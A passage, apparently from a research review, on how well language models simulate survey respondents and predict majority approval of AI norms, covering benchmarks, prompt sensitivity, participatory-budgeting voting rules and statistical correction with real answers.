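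Verasight sells surveys of real people, so this conclusion suits its business, but Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, reached a similar one in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Both problems also appeared when GPT-4.1 voted as personas built from census facts.

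### Do larger and newer models do better?

The best controlled comparison of model sizes is *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026), a benchmark of two Claude models and two Llama models. It used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models received demographic facts about real respondents. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another for the probability of each possible answer.

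The researchers also built a lookup table from real data. It predicts that a person will give the most common answer among other people with the same demographics. Its accuracy, which is far below 100%, shows how much accuracy is possible from demographics alone.

| Model | Exact matches, US survey | Exact matches, world survey | Distance from real distribution, US (single answer → probabilities) | Distance, world (single answer → probabilities) |
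|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.056 → 0.023 | 0.232 → 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.072 → 0.016 | 0.293 → 0.046 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.090 → 0.011 | 0.382 → 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.082 → 0.017 | 0.274 → 0.037 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |

The exact-match results are for the single-answer prompt. Larger models did better within the Llama family, but Sonnet, the most capable of the four models, did slightly worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B on both surveys. No model beat the lookup table. The three larger models were within 2.4 points of each other on the US questions. The gap between the best and worst models was almost eight points on the world questions.

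The choice of prompt changed which model looked best. The smallest model came closest to the real distribution on both surveys when asked for single answers, but was the furthest away on both when asked for probabilities. The other models probably improved more because probabilities can include opinions that are less typical of a profile.

The smaller models, however, often failed to give valid probabilities. On the world survey, 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 40% of Haiku's were unusable, compared with none of Sonnet's or Llama 3.3 70B's.

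The more capable models were not better at avoiding stereotypes. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a single demographic fact explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. When the models gave probabilities, Sonnet exaggerated the influence of demographics more than Haiku did on both surveys. Simulations like these could show a sharp partisan split over an AI norm that hardly divides real people.

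There is little sign that newer models have narrowed the spread. Cummins found no advantage for newer models in either study, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, produced the most accurate result in both. However, the two GPT-5 models in those studies were the small mini and nano versions. Neither Cummins nor Chen and colleagues tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, or measured whether models of the same generation now agree with each other more than earlier ones did.

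### Repeatable results and accurate results

A result is repeatable if running the same configuration again gives nearly the same answer, and accurate if that answer is close to what real people say. If three runs predict that 61%, 62% and 61% of participants approve of a norm, but 48% do, the simulation is highly repeatable but wrongly predicts that most participants approve.

More runs improve only the repeatability. If a configuration is off by $b$ points on average and single runs vary with a standard deviation of $s$, the typical error of an average over $n$ runs is

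$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With $b=10$ and $s=2$, the typical error is 10.2 points for one run and 10.0 for the average of a hundred runs. A margin of error calculated from the variation between runs would shrink from about 4 points to 0.4, making the wrong result look very precise.

Checking a simulation only by rerunning the same prompt can miss most of its instability. On the US questions in the July benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that rerunning the prompt changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's answers and 2.6% of Haiku's. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% and 10.8%, respectively, and rewriting the list of demographic facts as a sentence changed about 9%.

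The clearest test of the difference is a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, which their research centre summarises in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). The researchers surveyed real people about plant-based meat alternatives three times, a week apart, with a new sample each time. Over the same period, they generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They checked how consistent the results for the survey's 123 variables were from week to week.

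| How the researchers made the sample | Average share of consistency checks passed |
|---|---|
| A whole batch of respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best simulated samples were almost as repeatable as surveys of real people. But their agreement with the real answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than repeatability. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week, while opinions of particular products and relationships between variables were less stable. Predicted approval of a specific AI norm may well resemble these less stable results more than a broad preference.

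The same prompt can also stop giving the same results because companies update the models behind their services. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an earlier study of ChatGPT, found that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. Cummins used dated versions of the OpenAI models, such as the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which guards against silent updates for as long as OpenAI keeps those versions available.

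## When do shifts in individual predictions change the majority?

A shift in predicted approval changes the majority when it moves the predictions for many participants in the same direction and the AI norm is already close to its approval threshold. Errors that vary at random from person to person rarely change the majority in a large group, even when there are many errors.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

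Suppose 480 of 1,000 participants would approve of a norm, and a model has a 20% chance of getting each participant wrong, independently of the others. On average, it counts 96 approvers as disapprovers and 104 disapprovers as approvers. These 200 errors mostly cancel out, so the model predicts an average of 488 approvals, only eight too many.

Chance usually changes the count by no more than about 25 approvals either way, so about one run in six would give this norm a false majority. With 10,000 participants and the same error rate, fewer than one run in 500 would.

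Now suppose the model makes 200 mistakes, mostly in one direction. It counts 150 disapprovers as approvers and 50 approvers as disapprovers. Predicted approval is then 580 out of 1,000. With ten times as many participants, it would be about 5,800 out of 10,000, so the larger group doesn't correct the error.

Even independent errors don't cancel perfectly. If a model misjudges approvers and disapprovers at the same rate $e$, it turns a real approval rate of $p$ into

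$$p+e(1-2p)$$

on average, which is always closer to 50%. With an error rate of 20%, real approval of 70% becomes 62%. The norm keeps its majority but would fail a two-thirds threshold.

### How close the norm is to its threshold

The effect of a shared shift is easiest to calculate on the log-odds scale that Helm and Priebe used for paraphrases. If every participant has a 48% probability of approving, the log-odds are $\ln(0.48/0.52)=-0.08$. A shared shift of 0.2 raises them to 0.12, which is a probability of 53%, so the norm gains a majority. If every participant has a 70% probability, the norm already has a majority, and the same shift only enlarges it by raising the log-odds from 0.85 to 1.05 and the probability to 74%.

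With 1,000 participants, the sampling error is about 3 points either way, so a careful reader would treat 53% as a close result. With 100,000, the sampling error is about 0.3 points, so 53% looks like a clear majority even though the shift is still 5 points.

The shift needed to move a norm from a probability $p$ to a threshold $t$ is $\operatorname{logit}(t)-\operatorname{logit}(p)$. The table gives this shift for a 50% threshold and the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase would produce a shift at least that large. The calculations assume that all participants have the same probability and that shifts are normally distributed around zero.

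| Approval without a shift | Shift needed to reach 50% | Chance if shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 | Chance if it is 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.08 | 34% | 47% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 16% | 42% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2% | 35% |
| 30% | 0.85 | Below 0.1% | 21% |

The larger standard deviation, 1.06, is the Helm and Priebe estimate for one Mistral model. It is probably too high for personas that include participants' own words. But if shifts were that large, even a norm that 70% of participants reject could fairly easily appear to have majority support.

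### How the readout magnifies a shift

As with answer order, the readout can turn a small shift into a complete reversal. Taking the most probable answer in effect rounds each participant's probability of approval to 0% or 100%, so a shift that raises everyone from 48% to 53% raises measured support from 0% to 100%.

This depends on how the probabilities vary between people. In the second row below, 520 of 1,000 simulated respondents have a 5% probability of approving and 480 have a 95% probability:

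| Probabilities before the shift | Average probability, before → after | Support if each answer is rounded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 48% | 48% → 53% | 0% → 100% |
| 520 at 5%, 480 at 95% | 48% → 49% | 48% → 48% |
| Everyone at 70% | 70% → 74% | 100% → 100% |

The divided group's predictions barely change, because a shift on the log-odds scale has little effect on probabilities near 0% or 100%. Rounding also does no harm in this group, since no prediction is near 50%. Personas that give the model strong evidence about each participant should therefore make a count of approvals more stable.

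However, this kind of stability does not prove that the predictions are accurate. A model can also be very sure of its answers because it stereotypes people, as GPT-4.1 did with voters in California.

### An experiment with a city budget

An early experiment on this question, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It started from an online experiment in which 180 university students voted on how Zurich should spend 60,000 Swiss francs. The ballot had 24 projects, one for every combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transportation) and two costs (5,000 or 10,000 francs). In the main version, each voter chose five projects. The researchers then used GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B to simulate 180 voters filling in the same ballot. Both models are long out of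 date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Yang and colleagues compared rankings of the projects using Kendall's $\tau$ (tau), the share of project pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The $\tau$ between GPT-4's ranking and the students' ranking was 0.39, so about 70% of pairs were in the same order.

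Raising the temperature mostly added errors that cancelled out in the overall ranking. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5, the average difference between two of its ballots rose from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means the same projects and 1 means none in common. Yet the correlation between GPT-4's overall ranking and the students' ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37.

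Changing the list had a much larger effect on the totals. Reversing the order of the projects reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking, with a $\tau$ of −0.2. It changed GPT-4's ranking less, but when the researchers kept the order and reversed the project numbers, some of GPT-4's lowest-ranked projects rose towards the top. LLaMA-2's ranking was more stable in that test, with two of its top three projects staying near the top. Yang and colleagues report that $\tau$ dropped significantly for both models when they reversed the order or the numbers.

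The individual ballots showed little sign of these shifts because the models gave a convincing reason for each vote, whatever the order. Someone who checks a sample of simulated ballots for plausibility could therefore miss a shift that changes the outcome.

The shift was also not a simple preference for the top of the list, since the correlation between a project's rank and its number was not significant for either model in any version. But with only 24 projects, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be significant. LLaMA-2's reached 0.33 with the reversed order, so a moderate preference for one end of the list remains possible.

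### What personas added in Zurich

Yang and colleagues also wrote a persona for each student from the student's survey answers. The students had divided 100 points among the three project categories. The persona mentioned a "strong preference" for a category that got more than 50 points, and just a preference for one that got between 33 and 50. It also included the student's district and how much location, category and cost mattered to them.

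| Model | Match with the students' ranking ($\tau$), without → with personas | Match with individual ballots, without → with personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | −0.04 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.21 |

The last column divides the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one of them. Two ballots filled in at random would average about 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without personas was hardly better than chance. Ballots that share two projects score 0.25, and ballots that share three score 0.43, so GPT-4 with personas typically got about two of a student's five projects right. It still put 77% of project pairs in the right order overall, so many of its individual errors must have cancelled out.

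Without personas, GPT-4 systematically favoured certain projects. It gave free bicycle repair workshops 431% more votes than the students did and a bicycle trailer for public use 263% more, while five of the 24 projects got practically no votes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on a stereotype of what university students want. The personas reduced this bias but made GPT-4 favour projects in each voter's own district and favourite category more than the students did.

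In another version, voters could approve as many projects as they liked. Students approved anywhere from two to all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about five. If every simulated voter approves five of 24 projects, average support is 21%, and at most nine projects can have a majority. A model that approves too few projects could rank them all correctly and still be wrong about which ones most people support.

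Newer models also have trouble predicting absolute levels. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) tested how well Mistral Large 3 and other models predict the number of votes that real projects receive. When the prompt included relevant context for each project, Mistral's ranking correlated with the real one at $\tau$ = 0.39 in Toulouse and 0.56 in Warsaw, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the best conventional machine-learning models. Without context, Mistral sorted the projects into a few classes and predicted the same number of votes for every project in a class, and these predictions were quite inaccurate.

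### Voting rules that resist prediction errors

The voting rule also affects how much prediction errors change the outcome. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) compared several rules in *Generative AI voting* and found that, when models voted, the rules designed for proportional representation gave results closer to the real ones than the others did.

The usual rule in participatory budgeting, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project, then the next most popular, until the money runs out. The method of equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters, who can spend their share only on projects they voted for. A project wins if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. Phragmén's rule, the other proportional method in the study, gives voters money gradually and funds a project as soon as its supporters can afford it.

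An invented vote with 100 voters and a budget of 10,000 francs illustrates the difference. Under equal shares, each voter has 100 francs.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Supporters' combined money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert hall | 8,000 | 51 | 5,100 |
| Swimming pool | 8,000 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Park benches | 2,000 | 45 | 4,500 |

Utilitarian greedy funds the concert hall and then the benches. If a change in the prompt moves two voters from the hall to the pool, the pool wins instead, which changes how 80% of the budget is spent. Under equal shares, neither the hall nor the pool can win, because their supporters can't afford them. The benches win, and would still win with only 20 supporters. In a real vote, other cheap projects would use the remaining money.

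Majumdar and colleagues tested the rules on data from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. They built personas for 505 voters who had also answered a survey about their background, politics and project preferences. They used six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They also simulated the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and a survey in which people chose among five hypothetical projects.

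A simulated ballot's score is the share of pairs it ranked the same way as the real voter, counting only pairs in which the voter preferred one option to the other. Individual ballots matched on 84.5% of pairs in the US elections, 28% in the survey and 5.7% in the Aarau vote. Two Aarau ballots that each picked three of the 33 projects at random would match on about 9% of pairs, well below 50%, because most projects on a ballot get no points and so tie. The models therefore seem to have been very poor at predicting what individual Aarau voters wanted.

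The collective results were much closer. The simulated and real outcomes matched on 69.9% of pairs on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares usually selects more winners, which makes a match easier. When the researchers counted only its top winners, up to the number greedy selected, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

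Equal shares also reduced the effect of the ballot format, one of the choices in a configuration. When the researchers changed the format, for example from distributing points to simple approval, the preferences on the models' ballots were only 71% to 76% consistent, but the winners under equal shares were over 80% consistent. People's preferences were 97.1% consistent, partly because the researchers derived the simpler ballots in the Aarau vote from the points people had given.

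### What the resilience means

The stability of equal shares comes largely from the rule itself. Using only human votes, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) found in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* that neither changing the ballot format nor drawing random samples of 40 voters much changed which projects won under equal shares. They also found that the rule rarely funds expensive projects. In Aarau, 84% of winners stayed the same even with 80% of voters missing. As in the invented example, Majumdar and colleagues attribute the stability to cheap projects, which need so little support that they win under many different sets of votes.

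If a result stays the same when most votes are removed, it will also stay the same despite many bad predictions, so an unchanged result is little evidence that the predictions were good. The predictions could even share an error in the same direction without changing the result, for example if models underestimate support for expensive projects that would rarely win anyway.

The paper's 363 simulated elections combine different models, personas, formats and rules, but they are all based on one budget vote, one survey and three US elections. The researchers varied seven factors, but not the wording of the prompt or the order of the projects, so they didn't directly test the shifts that mattered in Zurich. A small neural network trained on the same personal details predicted both individual ballots and collective results slightly better than the language models did.

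Equal shares also can't determine whether a single AI norm has majority support, because the rule requires several winners and a budget, and a yes-or-no vote on one norm has neither. It could help select a set of norms, but a claim that "most people support this norm" would remain just as sensitive to shifts in individual predictions.

Using real votes wherever they exist also limits the effect of these shifts. If a model predicts votes only for the 30% of people who did not take part, a 5-point shift in its predictions moves the total by 1.5 points. Majumdar and colleagues simulated such mixtures and found that AI representatives restored more of the original outcome when they replaced people likely to abstain than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. Phragmén's rule and the method of equal shares also did somewhat better than the utilitarian greedy rule in these simulations.

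### Methods that use only the order of ratings

A shift in predicted ratings that preserves their order can change a count of approvals, but not the result of a process that uses only the order, such as the one Fish and colleagues designed. However, the order must be preserved across statements as well as across people, and a paraphrase may shift the ratings of one statement without shifting the others.

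Suppose five simulated respondents have predicted ratings of 5.2, 4.8, 3.7, 2.0 and 1.5 for statement X, and 5.0, 4.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.2 for statement Y. The goal is to choose a statement that represents two people well, so the process picks the one with the greater second-highest rating. Separately, any rating of at least 4 is counted as an approval.

| Predicted ratings | Second-highest rating (X, Y) | Chosen statement | Approvals out of five (X, Y) |
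|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8, 4.5 | X | 2, 2 |
| Both statements 0.5 higher | 5.3, 5.0 | X | 3, 2 |
| Only Y 0.5 higher | 4.8, 5.0 | Y | 2, 2 |

Raising all the ratings gives X a majority but does not change which statement the process chooses. If only Y's ratings rise, the choice changes, although neither statement gets a majority. So a method based on the order of the ratings protects against a model that rates every statement too high, but not against wording that raises one statement's ratings relative to the others.

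The protection also weakens near the ends of the scale. If a shift pushes several ratings up to the maximum of 6, they tie and no longer show which participants like the statement most.

### A guarantee for inaccurate predictions

Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much a process can still guarantee when its predictions are wrong. Their process writes a set of statements, called a slate, within a total word limit, and assigns each participant to one statement. Longer statements need more supporters. With 100 participants and a limit of 200 words, a 40-word statement uses a fifth of the words, so it needs 20 supporters.

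With perfect predictions and perfect drafting, the process guarantees that no group is unfairly left out. If 20 participants would all rate some possible 40-word statement at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, then at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 6 or higher. This guarantee is modest, since the other 19 could be less satisfied, but it holds for every such group and every possible statement.

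Boehmer and colleagues call predictions $\beta$-accurate if every predicted rating is within $\beta$ points of the participant's real rating. They also allow for three errors in drafting:

- The drafted statement may find its supporters only at a rating up to $\delta$ points lower than the process asked for.
- It may have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best possible statement would have.
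- The model may search only among statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length. GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

These errors weaken the guarantee on ratings by $2\beta+\delta$ points and limit it to groups that are larger by a factor of $1/(\gamma\mu)$. If drafting is perfect and $\beta$ is 1, at least one of the 20 people must have a statement that they rate 4 or higher, instead of 6 or higher. If $\beta$ is 2, the guaranteed rating falls to 2 out of 7, which is a very weak guarantee. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.9, the group must have at least 28 members instead of 20.

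The error counts twice because it can affect the predictions for both statements in a comparison. A participant might rate the assigned statement 4 and a better one 6. With $\beta=1$, the model could predict 5 for both, and the process could then select either. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other algorithm can improve on the worst-case loss of $2\beta+\delta$, even if all statements have the same length.

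The process can run without a known value of $\beta$, but anyone who wants to rely on the guarantee needs to know it. The guarantee also depends on the largest error, not the average. The predictions that Fish and colleagues tested were off by 0.93 points on average, so some must have been off by more, and a worst-case guarantee based on them would be weak. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's answers come with no guarantee and that individual answers can depend heavily on the prompt.

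The guarantee also requires a slow version of the process, which generates statements of every permitted length and at several levels of support. A faster version loses the guarantee if predictions contain errors. It might draft a statement for people who would rate it highly, wrongly predict that none of them would, and discard it. In the worst case, every participant could end up with a statement they would rate lowest.

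Typical results should be better than the guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues simulated 100 cases with 60 artificial participants, whose real ratings they could calculate exactly, and added errors to the predictions. Every version of the process did much better than the guarantee, and the fast version did nearly as well as the slow one. However, they drew each error at random, which makes the errors likely to cancel. When they made the errors more adversarial, the gap between the fast and slow versions grew. A shared shift that favours one statement and harms another is closer to the adversarial case.

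The guarantee concerns only fair representation, but the same definition of accuracy also gives a simple test for a majority. If every prediction is within $\beta$ points of the real rating, everyone with a predicted rating of at least $4+\beta$ approves at level 4, and no one with a prediction below $4-\beta$ does. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model predicts ratings of at least 3 for 80 of 100 participants, at least 4 for 60 and at least 5 for 45. The predicted approval is 60%, but the real figure could be anywhere from 45% to 80%, so the majority is uncertain. If 55 participants had predictions of at least 5, the norm would have a majority even if every prediction were off by the full point.

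## What makes predictions depend less on the prompt?

The most reliable way to keep the prompt from determining the result is to have a random sample of participants rate the AI norm and use their ratings to correct the prediction. Changing the simulation can remove some errors without new ratings, but nobody can tell how much error remains until people have rated the norm.

### Changes that need no new answers

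Averaging over answer orders and testing many paraphrases both make a result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. Neither removes an error that every version of the prompt shares, such as a stereotype of how a group votes.

Another change is to ask the model for the distribution of a group's answers instead of having it pose as one person at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, the model either answered 20 times as a member of the group or estimated the percentages directly. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. When the model posed as individuals,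 its answers were far too similar to one another.

The survey came out before the model's training period ended, so its training data may include some of the results. The method also gives one estimate for a whole group and can't use what an individual participant wrote.

### Latent-predisposition personas

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) presents a method that keeps individual personas but makes the differences between them more realistic. It addresses a problem that Suchecki and Florès also found, that simulated answers are too strongly correlated with each other. With ordinary personas that list demographics, party and ideology, simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's opinions.

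Raising the temperature, or telling the model that people often hold mixed views, weakens these correlations mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, these personas switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions between two runs, compared with 8% for people who answered the same survey twice, ten days apart.

The new method instead gives each persona lasting differences, in four steps:

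1. A random draw sets the persona's interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and its departures from its party's usual views. Personas with little interest in politics depart most often. One example is a strong Democrat who is more liberal than most similar people on bank regulation but more conservative on climate.
2. The model reads the persona and gives a probability for each answer.
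3. The researchers sharpen these probabilities so that the persona answers more consistently. At their chosen setting, a 55% probability on a yes-or-no question becomes 79%.
4. They adjust the results so that the totals for Democrats, Republicans and independents match those of a real survey.

The researchers then compared the correlations between 14 survey answers in the simulated and real data. With Qwen, and with all methods set to 90% of human consistency, the simulated correlations typically differed from the real ones by about 0.17 with the new personas and 0.23 with the best alternative. The correlations in two samples of real people differed by about 0.12, so the new personas closed roughly half of the gap between the best alternative and real people. They also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of survey and open-weight model, although their lead in one was small.

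Stability under rewording improved less. When the researchers reworded the questions, the new personas on Qwen were 90% as consistent as people, compared with at most 86% for the others. The personas still overreacted to context. Reading a news story changed real people's opinions on its topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but it changed the opinions of ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and those of the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48. On GPT-6.1-Sol, a simple instruction to vary the answers matched human correlations better than the new method did when both used totals by party.

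For an AI norm, the main limitation is the fourth step. It takes the level of approval from a real survey, but for a newly drafted norm, that level is what the process is meant to find out. Without this step, sharpening would magnify a shared shift, much as taking the most probable answer does. A rise from 48% to 53% would become a rise from 37% to 69%.

The departures from the party line are also random and don't come from anything a participant said, so they can make a simulated public more realistic as a whole without making it represent the participants any better.

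### Correcting the total with real answers

Better prompts can bring predictions closer to human answers, but Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this improvement does not guarantee accurate predictions for the next question. They also cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

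Prediction-powered inference allows for wrong predictions and uses real answers to measure the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for machine-learning predictions in general, including in genomics and astronomy. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

The model first predicts the answers of all $N$ participants. A random subsample $S$ of $n$ participants then gives real answers, and the corrected estimate is

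$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}\left(y_j-\hat{y}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted answer of participant $i$, and $y_j$ is the actual answer of participant $j$, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. The first term is the mean prediction for everyone. The second is the mean of actual minus predicted answers in the subsample.

Suppose one prompt predicts that 58% of participants approve of a norm and another predicts 47%. The process asks 500 randomly chosen participants, and 49% of them approve. If each prompt's average prediction in the subsample equals its overall average, the corrected estimates are

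$$58+(49-58)=49\qquad\text{and}\qquad 47+(49-47)=49$$

The prompts disagreed about whether the norm had a majority, and the correction removes the disagreement.

In practice, a subsample's average prediction differs slightly from the overall average. If predictions made with the first prompt averaged 60% approval in the subsample, the corrected estimate would be 58 + (49 − 60) = 47%. If the predictions are good, the subsample probably contains slightly too many approvers, so this adjustment is useful.

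Over many random subsamples, the mean prediction in a subsample averages out to the overall mean prediction, so on average the predictions cancel out of the formula and leave the real approval rate, however bad the prompt is.

### What a bad prompt costs

A bad prompt makes the corrected estimate less precise. The margin of error depends on how much the individual errors vary, not on how far the prompt's total is from the truth. The next table adds invented error rates to the example and assumes there are many more than 500 participants.

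| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 58% | 47% |
| Participants wrongly counted as approvers | 12% | 24% |
| Participants wrongly counted as disapprovers | 3% | 26% |
| Corrected estimate | 49% | 49% |
| Margin of error | ±3.3 points | ±6.2 points |
| Margin of error with tuning | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |

The 500 real answers alone give a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding the first prompt's predictions reduces it because they are correct for 85% of participants, even though they overestimate overall approval by nine points. The second prompt's estimate of overall approval is only two points off, but its predictions for individual participants are no better than guesses, so using them adds noise.

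*PPI++* (2023) introduced tuning, which avoids most of this loss of precision. Tuning multiplies every prediction in the formula by the weight that makes the estimate most precise. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the real answers. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7 for the first prompt and 0 for the second.

The correction makes predictions from different prompts agree, but even the smallest margin of error in the table leaves a range of about 46% to 52%, which is too wide to show whether a majority approves of the norm. Distinguishing 49% from 50% with real answers alone would take about 9,600 randomly chosen people.

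### When the correction works

The subsample must be random. If the 500 people are volunteers who approve of the norm more than other participants with the same predicted approval, the corrected estimate will be too high. Inviting people at random doesn't fully solve this if many of them don't reply. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* notes that the method doesn't by itself correct for people who don't respond or can't be reached.

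People must also answer honestly, because the formula treats their answers as the truth. If some say they approve of a norm only because disapproving would look irresponsible, the corrected estimate includes their false approval. People must also rate the same wording that the process reports on, since a paraphrase can change their answers too.

Finally, the prompt writer must choose the prompt before seeing the answers. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts whose yes-or-no predictions are unrelated to the real answers and to each other. Without tuning, the choice of prompt would randomly shift each corrected estimate by about 2.2 points. The highest of the 20 estimates would be about 4 points too high on average, enough to turn 49% into 53%. Tuning would greatly reduce this effect by giving such useless predictions very little weight, but picking a prompt by its result would still be unsafe.

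A prompt writer can use some of the real answers to improve the prompt and the rest for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a more efficient version of this for training a predictor. It divides the answers into several parts and uses each part to correct the predictions of a model trained on the other parts, so every answer can help with both training and correction.

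### How much the predictions add

In tests on simulated respondents, the correction removed most of the error, but the predictions added little to the real answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real answers to each of three questions, which asked about food intake, people's standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of decisions.

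Averaged over the questions, four ways of simulating respondents missed the true average by 35% to 86% without correction and by 3% to 5% with the tuned correction. The untuned formula was less precise than the 100 real answers alone.

The best tuned result made the 100 real answers as precise as 114, but this was for food intake. On the Supreme Court question, which most resembles an AI norm, the average weight on the predictions was only about 0.05, so nearly all the information came from the 100 people. The language models were small, and stronger ones might do better.

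Larger applications have also had modest gains. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* covered 83 survey questions, and the best language-model predictions improved estimates of averages as much as collecting about 3% more answers would. Predictions from conventional models trained on earlier survey data were equivalent to 7% to 12% more answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than collecting another 1,275 human decisions would have.

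Researchers who have enough human answers to estimate a model's error may do just as well using those answers alone. This objection seems strong for a single yes-or-no norm, since the sample already gives an unbiased estimate. Correcting the model's predictions is more useful when a process has many norms and few answers to each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict which new questions will need the most human answers. Errors in those predictions make the results less precise but don't bias them.

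Correcting the total also doesn't correct the predictions for individuals. In one test by Krsteski and colleagues, applying the overall correction to subgroups reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A process that uses individual predictions to match participants with statements would still have the original errors in those predictions.

### A test with predictions made in advance

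Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (November 2026) preregistered the predictions in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, recording them before the survey began. The model therefore could not have memorised the results, and the researchers could not adjust the prompt to fit them.

The study used an annual survey of the Baltimore area. For each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, GPT-4.1 received a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. A new sample of 1,161 residents answered the same 22 questions in 2026.

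The researchers tested whether the simulation ranked the questions in the right order on six measures. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, and 0 means the simulated order had no relationship to the right one.

| What the researchers ranked | Rank correlation | Passed the preregistered test? |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | Yes |
| How much answers varied | 0.31 | No |
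| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | Yes |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | Yes |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | Yes |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | No |

Repeated questions do not fully explain the result for average answers. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation rose to 0.80 without them. The failure on ideology is partly because most questions were about local matters on which conservatives and liberals hardly differed. The predicted order was also more accurate for behaviours and experiences (0.85) than for attitudes and perceptions (0.63), which are closer to approval of a norm.

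The predicted levels were less reliable than the order. Half of the simulated averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but some errors were large enough to predict a majority where there was none. The simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but 37.5% had. It predicted that 75% would choose to stay in their current home, but 30% did. For 20 of the 22 questions, the distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the real one.

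These results support using simulations to choose which draft norms to put to people first, but not to announce which have majority support. Bafna and colleagues similarly recommend using simulations to screen survey questions before testing them with people. They used only one prompt, so their study does not show whether another reasonable prompt would have produced the same order.

### Statements that no participant has rated

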